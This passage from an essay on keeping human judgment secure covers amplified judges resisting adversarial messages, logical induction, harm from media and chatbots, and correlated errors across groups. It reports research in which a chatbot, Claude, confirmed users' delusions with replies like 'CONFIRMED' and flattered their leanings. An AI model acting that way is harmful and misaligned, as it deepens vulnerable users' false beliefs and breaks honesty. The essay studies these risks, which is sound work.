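The attacker still controls the original message but no longer controls exactly what each judge sees. The judges can rephrase questions at random, which makes it hard for the attacker to plant a particular set of words. They can also treat one strong intuition as evidence instead of a verdict. To succeed, the attacker has to design a message whose dangerous part survives this processing.

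Christiano called the goal security amplification. The improved process would train a new judge, judges of that kind would form the next process, and so on. He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack instead of adding a fixed amount. If an attack costs $1,000 at first and each round doubles the cost, it will cost about $1 million after ten rounds. If each round adds $1,000, it will cost only $11,000. The method needs a fairly reliable judge at the start, because it will probably fail if ordinary messages often cause bad judgments.

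Some flaws are harder to see when an argument is split into steps and each step goes to a different judge. For example, someone might argue that gravity is a law, that every law has a lawmaker, and that gravity therefore has a lawmaker. One judge may accept the first premise because physicists speak of laws, and another may accept the second because parliaments pass them, without either noticing that "law" has changed its meaning. Splitting the argument also cannot reveal evidence that the speaker left out. And if 50 judges each approve a step that is 95 percent likely, they will approve a bad argument unless someone multiplies the probabilities.

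Dai raised the more general problem that people can use much of their knowledge only when they consider a task as a whole. A translator, for example, relies on context to choose the right meaning of an ambiguous sentence. Judges who see only fragments may be too literal and may not even notice the ambiguity. Larger pieces would let judges use more of what they know, but would also give an attacker more room to corrupt them. Christiano accepted that the method would lose some abilities and hoped that the system could recover them by learning from outside sources. Dai replied that such learning brings back the same choice between large and small pieces.

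The method needs experiments more than further debate, and Christiano pointed out that people could run them without advanced AI. Groups of people could evaluate arguments in pieces, and researchers could compare their verdicts with those of people who read the whole text. Christiano spent part of a summer trying the method and became more optimistic, but warned that it would be hard to tell whether it improved security. He later added that this way of splitting tasks could not work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

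### An argument that survives every review

Christiano hesitated to call an argument unreasonable if it still convinces people however often they review their own judgment. Such an argument would defeat this method. The judges can split a step further if it contains a trick, and they can review the review if it is at fault. But if an argument passes at every level, an attacker only needs to find that argument, however many rounds the judges add.

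The history of mathematics suggests that an argument could survive careful checking and still be bad. In the late nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege built his theory of arithmetic on a principle that, roughly, lets any property define a set of the things that have it. Careful readers could have checked every step, and then rechecked their own work, without finding anything wrong. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Frege's principle implies that this set exists, but it would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. When Russell told him, Frege accepted at once that his system was in trouble, so the argument had failed by his own standards. Russell found the problem by deriving a new consequence from the principle, not by rechecking the original steps.

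### Logical induction as an ideal

A reasoner with limited time may be unable to reject every bad argument. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a weaker standard and prove that a computer program can meet it. Their imagined reasoner gives each mathematical statement a price between $0 and $1, which serves as the statement's probability. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a slow and reliable process publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices.

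If a reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses have a limit but the possible gains do not. A trader can also profit from inconsistent prices alone. If a statement and its denial each cost 30 cents, buying both for 60 cents guarantees a payout of a dollar, even if the trader doesn't know what the statement means.

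A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose a strategy on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, a trader that needs n² steps is efficient, and takes 2,500 steps on day 50. The definition offers no protection against a trader that needs 2ⁿ steps, which is about a quadrillion on day 50. It also requires a trader's orders to change smoothly with prices, because otherwise a statement such as "this statement costs less than 50 cents" might have no stable price.

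The program that meets this standard simulates its attackers. Each day it adds more traders to its list, gives them budgets, combines them into one large firm, and searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Over time its prices come to reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could have exploited. Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. As n grows, the price on day n of the claim that the nth run will output one of these numbers approaches $1, even though it might not be possible to finish that run until long after day n.

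Garrabrant and colleagues describe the program's running time as "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use. The program can also run every strategy it has to resist. People cannot do this, and a capable AI system may instead be able to simulate the person it is attacking. Human persuaders also seldom lose anything when an argument fails, whereas a trader who bets on false statements runs out of money.

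Even a reasoner with unlimited computing power could resist exploitation and still be wrong on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would remain one if every price were set to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". Traders could profit from the mistake only by a limited amount, and the definition forbids only unlimited gains. This is a reasonable standard for a reasoner with infinitely many days ahead, but it is much less reassuring for a person, who could lose their savings to an impostor in a single day.

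There is also no general way to calculate when the prices will become reliable. Suppose a formula gave the day after which the price of any theorem would stay above any chosen level below $1. A computer could then determine whether a statement has a proof by searching for one while checking the price. The search would eventually find a proof if one existed. Otherwise, the price would settle below $1, and the computer would eventually find it below some level after the day the formula gave for that level, which would show that the statement has no proof. But no procedure can determine this for every statement in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs, so no such formula can exist.

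## Can a person avoid states of mind that harm them?

The second security condition is that no input should put a person into a harmful state. Programs must meet a similar condition, but engineers can protect them in ways that don't work for minds.

A mail server can scan an attachment for malicious code without running it, but a person can't examine a sentence without understanding it, and understanding it may be enough to do the harm. Someone who wonders whether an account of a plane crash will keep them awake can only find out by reading it. An engineer who is unsure about an attachment can open it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a crash affects nothing else. The nearest thing people have is imagination, but they imagine a frightening experience with the same mind they want to protect. If a bad file gets through anyway, the engineer can wipe the machine and restore a backup,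 whereas a person who wishes they had never seen something will still remember it.

Another person can check the material first, as when a parent watches a film before showing it to a child. This moves the risk to the parent instead of removing it, and it works only if the parent can predict how the child will react.

A harmful state of mind can also affect the judgment a person needs to recognize it. When FFmpeg crashes, its programmers can see that something is wrong, because the crash doesn't affect their judgment. But a man who believes his neighbors are spying on him will probably think his constant watchfulness is sensible.

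### Harmful by whose standards?

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about most. Her examples include having a first child, fighting in a war and converting to a religion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she argues that people cannot rationally compare having such an experience with avoiding it, because they don't know what it will be like and it will change how they value things.

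In *Whose Preferences?* (2020), Paul applies this to Mrs. Black, who does not want life-prolonging treatment if she ever stops recognizing her family and friends. She then develops dementia and no longer recognizes them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul argues that Mrs. Black has no deeper preference that could settle the conflict, and that "there is no temporally neutral fact about what the individual prefers."

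The second security condition measures harm by the standards a person held beforehand, so it gives priority to the earlier Mrs. Black's judgment. Paul's argument shows a problem with this, because the earlier Mrs. Black was judging a life she could not imagine, and the later one has to live with the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If he does lose them, he may see the change as simply growing up.

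Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, would give weight to both selves. Suppose the earlier Mrs. Black rates a year with dementia at −10 and the later one rates it at +8. The year is bad overall only if the earlier self gets more than about 44 percent of the weight. Paul objects that this treats a person's future self as somebody else, and that it may be impossible to put the two ratings on one scale.

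Some critics think people can know enough in advance to choose sensibly. They imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be rational to look. By the same reasoning, if you learn that nearly everybody who left a sect regretted joining it, you have a reason to stay away, even if you don't know what membership is like. But the philosopher Sarah Moss points out that you can infer your own chances from a statistic about a group only if you can rule out belonging to a subgroup with different chances.

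There may also be no clear moment to refuse. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that transformative changes can build up gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love, where decades together transform people even though no single coffee or dinner does.

A person who refused everything that might change their values would be safe, just as a decoder that rejects every file is safe, but they would never have children or fall in love. The security condition must therefore forbid fewer states of mind. The easiest to include are those that people reject both before entering them and after leaving them.

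### Flashing images

On December 16, 1997, about 7 million Japanese children were watching the cartoon *Pokémon* when the screen flashed red and blue about 12 times a second for roughly four seconds. Hospitals examined 685 children, about one viewer in 10,000, for suspected seizures and admitted 150. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* mentions an earlier accident in 1993, when three British viewers had seizures during a television commercial.

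The flashes caused seizures without making any claim or argument. This effect is the closest human equivalent of the FFmpeg crash. Paul's question hardly applies here, because the child, the parents and the doctors all agree that a seizure is bad.

According to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, about one person in 4,000 has the condition. Estimates of how many people have an abnormal brain response to flashing light range from 0.3 to 8 percent, and most of these people may never have a seizure. The sensitivity is most common between ages 8 and 25, so a children's cartoon reached many of those most at risk.

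Most of the affected viewers could not have known they were photosensitive. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76 percent of them were having their first seizure. Doctors can test for photosensitivity by flashing lights at a patient while recording the brain's electrical activity, but the flashes can themselves trigger a seizure. The same case report describes a patient who had convulsions during an eye examination that uses flashes. A study done after the broadcast, listed in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, concluded that healthy young people may have a hidden sensitivity that shows up only under a dim, deep red flicker.

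People who know that visual stimuli can trigger their seizures can protect themselves. *Visually sensitive seizures* (2022) recommends precautions that include sitting at least two meters from the screen, covering one eye and wearing dark glasses. Avoidance can still fail. According to *Reflex Epilepsy*, about 10 percent of patients with television-induced seizures feel drawn to the screen "like a magnet" before the seizure begins.

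Broadcasters can protect viewers from seizures triggered by flashing images. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes guidelines, first developed in Britain and Japan, that restrict flashes faster than three per second and flashing areas larger than a quarter of the screen. In Japan, seizures from television broadcasts became less common after the rules took effect. Like the repair to FFmpeg, the rules work because a machine can check the images before they reach anyone vulnerable, and because viewers lose almost nothing of value. But the rules bind only those who accept them. The same article reports two patients who had seizures triggered by toy pens with flashing red lights, which no broadcasting rule covers.

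### News of a suicide

Researchers have long suspected that some news reports about suicide lead to further suicides. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues combined the studies that compared deaths before and after such reports in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020). A rate ratio of 1.13 in the table means 13 percent more deaths than expected.

| What the media reported | Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95 percent interval) | Median follow-up |
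|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| The method the celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, for each extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million would normally die by suicide in four weeks. A 13 percent increase would mean 13 more deaths, or about one for every 770,000 inhabitants. Almost no one who hears such news is harmed in this way, so a study of the average reader could miss an effect that causes deaths.

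The last row gives the effect of a single article, so it doesn't show that ordinary reporting is harmless. If each article added 0.2 percent, 61 articles would together add 13 percent. The interval also includes no effect, and the studies mixed very different kinds of report. Stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis may prevent deaths, and a filter that removed every mention of suicide would remove those stories too.

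The studies cannot prove that the reports caused the deaths. Their results also differed widely, and studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, in which case 13 percent is too high. The estimate fell to 10 percent when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues included weaker studies, and also when they counted one much-studied death only once. Still, a causal effect is the most plausible explanation. A bad economy could raise the number of suicides in a given month, but it would not explain why the increase was largest for the method reported in the news.

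The people most at risk are those who have already thought about suicide. In a US survey that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite, 4 percent of adults had seriously considered it in the previous year. Unlike most of the children in Japan, many of these people know that they are vulnerable. Knowing this may not help them much, because they learn the news from a headline before they can decide whether to avoid it. Recovery can't be the main protection either, because some people die before they can recover. They therefore have to rely mainly on help from other people and more careful reporting.

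Many countries have guidelines for reporting on suicide that ask journalists to leave out the method, avoid romanticizing the death and tell readers where to find help. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines appeared, reports were 33 percent more likely to leave out the method and 56 percent more likely to include accurate information about suicide and its prevention. Only three studies counted deaths. Their combined results showed a 3 percent fall in suicides, with an interval from a 16 percent fall to an 11 percent rise.

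That interval is too wide to show whether the guidelines work. If celebrity reports raised suicides by 13 percent for four weeks twice a year, the yearly total would be about 2 percent higher. Guidelines that halved the effect would lower the total by about 1 percent, which these studies could not have detected. Austria had the largest fall, and it was clearest in regions where the media worked closely with the guidelines' developers. Cooperation matters because most guidelines are voluntary and editors must decide whether a headline is sensational, which is much harder than counting flashes with a machine.

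### Long conversations with chatbots

Since 2025, psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions began or grew worse while they spent long hours talking to a chatbot. Some call this "AI psychosis", although *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, points out that the term is a description and not an established diagnosis.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of usage data. The team, which included Anthropic employees, used the company's language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. The models rated about 1,140 conversations (0.076 percent) as having a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About 720 (0.048 percent) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. About one conversation in 300 showed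 a user in a severely vulnerable condition, such as an acute crisis.

The false belief usually began as a user's own suspicion, such as being under surveillance. The user would ask "am I crazy?", and Claude would answer with words like "CONFIRMED" and treat a technical glitch as evidence. The user would then return with a larger conspiracy theory. Some users ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most users who adopted such beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

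Because most of these users did not notice the harm, their own ratings are a poor guide to it. In a separate set of rated conversations, those in which someone had adopted a false belief received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Those in which someone had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it, received a smaller share. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that a treatment that radically changes people can undermine even a randomized experiment. If a chatbot changes what its users count as a good conversation, comparing their satisfaction with other people's will not show whether it harmed them.

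The percentages also count conversations, not people, which makes them easy to misread. If each user had 500 conversations a year and every conversation carried the same independent risk of 0.048 percent, about 21 percent of users would adopt a false belief at least once that year. If instead the same few users adopted a false belief in every conversation, only about one user in 2,000 would be affected. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell which case is closer to the truth.

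Because severe cases are so rare, even a low error rate in the classifier can greatly distort the count. If it mistook one harmless conversation in 2,000 for a severe case, about 750 of the 1,140 it flagged would be false alarms. In tests, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is not precise enough to rule this out. The classifier could also undercount, because it could not detect harm that users never mentioned. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, and they expect the rates to differ for other chatbots.

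The data do not show how often chatbots cause delusions. Suppose one adult in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year, and a billion adults use chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect, 200,000 users would become psychotic every year, and many would talk to a chatbot about it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for more than a century.

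Individual cases show how hard it is to separate causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he began treatment. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have kept the delusion going, but his illness may also have made him withdraw from people and turn to the chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

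The most likely account is that chatbots make some existing problems worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerability and heavy use combine with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to make things up. A chatbot that agrees with everything doesn't raise the doubts that a friend might. But this mechanism is provisional, and *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* shows that the published cases often don't even measure how much the person used the chatbot.

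Isolated people and those prone to psychosis seem to be at greatest risk. Some may know from an earlier episode that they are vulnerable, but others will not. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* refers to reports of delusions in people with no history of mental illness. Having no such history is weak evidence of safety, as having no history of seizures was for the children who had their first one in 1997.

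Avoidance is unreliable here because people seek out the conversations that harm them. The 19-year-old's parents were the ones who noticed that he had become more secretive. The doctors in the case of manic psychosis suggest asking patients about their chatbot use and, where necessary, agreeing on a plan to restrict it during acute illness. Developers can also train chatbots to agree less readily, but the usual training signals may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer. Choosing the answers it rated highest had little effect on how often harmful agreement and similar behavior occurred.

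### What people can realistically aim for

The *Pokémon* broadcast alone refutes the absolute condition. Some people who have never had a seizure would have one after a few seconds of flashing light. This doesn't prove that every person has such a weakness, but few people could show that they have none. Nobody designed the broadcast to cause seizures. Randomly generated files never crashed FFmpeg in this way, whereas ordinary television, news and conversation have all preceded serious harm, and television plainly caused it.

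The graded condition can still work if it specifies the states to avoid and the attacker to plan for. For states that people can leave, it should also limit how long each one lasts. Suppose someone has a 2 percent chance each year of falling into a delusion that lasts a year, so they lose about a week per year on average. Halving the chance would reduce the average loss to about half a week, but if a friend notices and gets them help within a month, it falls to less than a day.

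Recovery also makes a better answer to Paul's question possible in some cases. A person who has recovered from a delusion can look back and judge it, and make a plan with a doctor or a friend in case it returns. If they rejected the delusion before it began and reject it again afterwards, the plan does not simply impose one self's preferences on another. People do not recover from advanced dementia or death, so they cannot make this later judgment. For dementia the dispute about standards remains, and for suicide the condition has to be about prevention.

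Avoiding harmful states of mind depends heavily on other people, since someone in such a state may be the last to notice it. A friend can help only if they have not been drawn into the same belief.

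## Can a population avoid making the same error together?

The third security condition limits the share of a population that a single input can mislead, so that the others can help. Identical copies of a program fail this condition completely. Every unpatched copy of FFmpeg has the same flaw, so the same video crashes all of them.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers first proposed N-version programming as a remedy in 1978. Several programmers each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

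In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that had been through several million tests. The students' programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million.

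Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Two of those 1,255 inputs each made eight programs fail.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at each point is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. Studying at different universities did not prevent this, since every shared fault in the early analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

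Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would be wrong on about 37 inputs in a million. That is about one-nineteenth of the average single program's failure rate, but if the programs' errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong on only about one input in a million.

The experiment covered one small program, and supporters of the method disputed it. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently in a system that must almost never fail. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce,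 and people are experimenting with them, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If the same AI model writes every version, the versions may well share its mistakes.

### How many independent judges is a crowd worth?

The corresponding hope for people is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with the same probability, above one half, and their votes are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time with 11 voters and 98 percent with 101.

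Keeping votes secret does not make voters independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot courtroom. If a lying witness fools one of them, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

One can calculate how much this matters. Let each of n people be wrong with probability e, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two are always wrong together. The share of the group that is wrong varies from question to question, with variance

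e(1 − e)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For m independent people the variance would be e(1 − e)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges,

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding a million more people would not raise it above 10, because m can never exceed 1/ρ.

A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for some tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that ten people judging how short texts relate to each other are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli counts an answer as right if it agrees with the majority of 100 people, so an error that most people share, the kind that matters here, would count as right.

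The formula measures how much the share of wrong answers varies, not how often people are wrong, and it can't show how bad the worst case is. Imagine two towns of 1,000 people each, where every person is wrong on 10 percent of questions and the correlation is 0.1.

- In Ashby, one question in 91 fools everybody. On the others, each person has an independent 9 percent chance of being wrong.
- In Barton, nobody is ever wrong on 9 questions out of 19. On the other 10, each person has an independent 19 percent chance of being wrong.

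Each town is equivalent to about 10 independent judges, but an attacker who finds the right question can mislead all of Ashby, while a majority of Barton will practically never be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that something its members share has made each of them more likely to be wrong than right. For Ashby, that chance stays at about 1.1 percent however many people move there.

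What people share may be the way they see, the information they have, or the adviser they ask.

### Shared perception

Altered images that fool one image-labeling program often fool others, as Shah noted, so researchers have tested whether they also fool people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten neural networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They showed these to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and asked which of two things each photograph showed. For comparison, they also showed photographs with the alteration upside down, which has almost no effect on the networks. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran,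 Goldman and colleagues, 2023), from an overlapping team, puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. People with unlimited time generally identified the photographs correctly.

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three experiments without a time limit, each with about 390 people. In one, for example, participants saw two slightly different versions of an omelet picture and chose which looked more like a cat. When the alteration changed no pixel by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255, people picked the same version as the networks 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. A network that had not been used to make the images picked that version 85.3 percent of the time.

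That is a net shift of about two people in a hundred, among people who had little else to guide their choice. Veerabadran and colleagues note that an effect too weak to matter for one person can still be reliable across a population, and a two-point shift could decide a close election. But nobody in these experiments voted or judged a politician. The team leaves open whether similar alterations could make a face look more trustworthy.

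*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects. The researchers altered images using networks trained to resist small alterations, whose mistakes seem more like human ones. The alterations were bigger than those in the omelet experiment, but less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90 percent of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers altered images to suggest a particular animal, participants chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

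The 60 percent figure combines answers from 119 participants about many images. It could mean that each image misled 60 percent of people, which would be far above any tolerable limit. It could also mean that 60 percent of the images misled everyone, or that some participants were much easier to mislead than others. Gaziv and colleagues say they don't know which of these effects are common to all humans. It is also unclear whether the answers were mistakes, because if someone repaints a picture of a dog until most people see a crab, "crab" may be a fair description of it.

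Some earlier claims in this field have not held up. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks about adversarial images was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the available answers. Together, the experiments show that people share some weaknesses when they glimpse a picture or have to guess, but not that an altered picture can make most people misjudge something they have time to examine.

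### Shared information

People who see and reason well can still all make the same error if they learn from each other's choices. Economists study this with a game. A hidden urn is either A, with two red balls and one blue, or B, with two blue and one red. Players take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it is.

Suppose the urn is A, but the first two players draw blue and say "B". The third draws red. She can infer two blue draws from the others' guesses and has seen one red, so B is still twice as likely as A, and she also says "B". Her guess reveals nothing about her ball, so the fourth player and everyone after him are in the same position she was. All of them guess wrong, even though each makes the best guess they can from what they know. This is called an information cascade.

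The first two players both draw blue with probability 1/9 and both draw red with probability 4/9. Otherwise their draws cancel out and the next two players start again, assuming that players guess the color of their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced. A wrong cascade is therefore a quarter as likely as a right one, and one long game in five ends with everybody wrong. Someone who looked only at their own ball would be wrong one time in three. Learning from others makes each person more accurate on average, but it replaces scattered errors with one that everybody shares. If 1,000 players wrote down their guesses before hearing anyone else's, about 667 would be right, and the majority would almost never be wrong.

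Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran a game of this kind and paid participants for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses favored one urn strongly enough to make following them rational. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people were really weighing the evidence in this way and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better. Following that rule makes a player's own guesses somewhat less accurate but helps everyone who comes later, because each guess then reveals a new ball.

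Cascades are also fragile. A thousand people may agree because of only two draws, so anyone who publicly draws a few more balls can change all their minds. But an attacker can also start a cascade. Two fake reviews may be enough to create one in favor of a bad restaurant if later customers take them for the honest opinions of strangers. Without a cascade, the attacker would have to mislead the customers one by one.

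### Shared advisers

A cascade forms only when people can see what others chose. An AI system can make people agree without that, because many of them consult the same system in private. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) observes this pattern among forecasters. Two colleagues who reach the same conclusion after separate conversations with a chatbot may each mistake the other's agreement for independent support.

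Suppose each person is right 60 percent of the time on their own, but a share r of them adopt an adviser's answer instead. When the adviser is wrong, the share of people who are right falls to 0.6(1 − r), which is less than half once r exceeds one sixth. In a large group, the majority will therefore be wrong whenever the adviser is, even if 83 percent of people ignore it. If people are right 90 percent of the time on their own, this happens only when more than about 44 percent of them follow the adviser.

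Copies of one model tend to choose alike, though different users might not all get the same answer. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), each copy in a group of four had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in something. The target was for a third of the copies to take part on average. When every prompt contained the same identifying code, two models' groups missed this target by 3.5 to 3.8 times as much as independent choosers would. Four copies that always made the same choice would miss it by 4 times as much on the same measure. When each copy received its own random number, it took part exactly when the number was below one third, in all 768 cases.

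People who use AI also produce more similar work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes research in which stories written with AI help were rated more creative but resembled each other more. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play but led players toward similar openings. But similar stories are not errors, and a chess opening may become popular because it is good.

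In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from a set of 30, including investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. The gap between people with opposite leanings still narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers surveyed expected it to widen. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, so at least some of the convergence was toward the truth. The experiment did not test whether the remaining errors became more alike.

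In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, people's errors became less alike when they had help from AI. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8 percent of the time and their majority votes 70.5 percent, 5.1 points below what would be expected if their errors were independent. With AI help while making their diagnoses, individuals were right 75.5 percent of the time and their majority votes 82.6 percent, only 2.3 points below the figure expected for independent errors. This may be because the AI corrected mistakes that many people shared, such as overlooking the same faint sign, but left their individual mistakes in place.

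This benefit depends on good advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment, the advice lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points, or by 11 when the stakes were higher. Someone who says "I don't know" does not add to a shared error, so an adviser that discourages this answer can lead more people to make the same mistake.

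Consulting several AI systems helps less than their number suggests. Kohli compared nine models from seven companies, all older than today's best, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

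A shared adviser can therefore reduce or create shared errors, depending on whether it is right where people tend to be wrong. None of these experiments tested an adviser that an attacker had corrupted. Such an adviser's accuracy on ordinary questions would offer little reassurance, because it would be the reason people trusted the adviser on the question the attacker cared about.

### Who gains from diversity?

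Differences between people protect a group only if they lead to different errors. Reading different newspapers protects a group against a forgery planted in one of them, but not against a weakness in human vision. Different political loyalties make people suspicious of different speakers, so no speaker will easily win over everyone, but those loyalties may not protect them from an impostor who claims to be from the bank. A varied group may also have more in common than it seems to, like the programmers at two universities or the models from seven companies.

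Even real diversity has a drawback. Suppose a population has five equally large groups, and each bad message has a 20 percent chance of fooling any one group. If the groups are all alike, a message fools either everyone or no one. If they are different enough to be fooled independently, the chances are as follows.

| Outcome of one bad message | Groups all alike | Groups independent |
|---|---|---|
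| Someone is fooled | 20% | 67% |
| Most people are fooled | 20% | 6% |
| Everyone is fooled | 20% | 0.03% |

On average, a message fools 20 percent of people in both cases, but diversity spreads the harm across more messages. This helps in an election, where a false story has to fool many people to change the result, but hurts in an office where one employee's password lets a thief into every computer. A thief can also look for the easiest target. Getting in costs $1,000 if everyone costs $1,000 to fool, but only $100 if the cost varies from $100 to $10,000.

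Knight and Leveson's programs show the same trade-off with real failures. If everyone used the same average program, about 700 inputs in a million would make it fail for everyone. If users were divided equally among all 27 programs, about 16,500 inputs would make at least one program fail, but none would make more than 8 fail, which would affect about 30 percent of users. Whether the mixture is safer depends on how much failure the population can tolerate. None of the inputs would affect more than a third of users, but 704 would affect more than a tenth, almost exactly as many as would make a single average program fail. These inputs were random, and an attacker might find one that does more damage.

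A group's vote can be less accurate than its best member. In one of Kohli's tests, the best model alone was right 84.2 percent of the time, while the nine models voting together were right 77.7 percent of the time. Everyone might therefore do better by reasoning like the best member, but identifying that member requires knowing the right answers, and everyone who copied it would also copy its mistakes.

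Diversity also allows people who aren't fooled by a message to warn those who are, an advantage the table leaves out. The two groups have to be in contact and trust each other, and people who differ greatly in values or sources often lack that contact or trust. But too much contact too early can start a cascade. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) cites research in which groups solved problems better when their subgroups were only partly connected, so that one early answer did not displace all the others. A committee can get some of the same benefit by having its members write down their judgments before discussing them.

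## How much does deliberate search for persuasive messages achieve?

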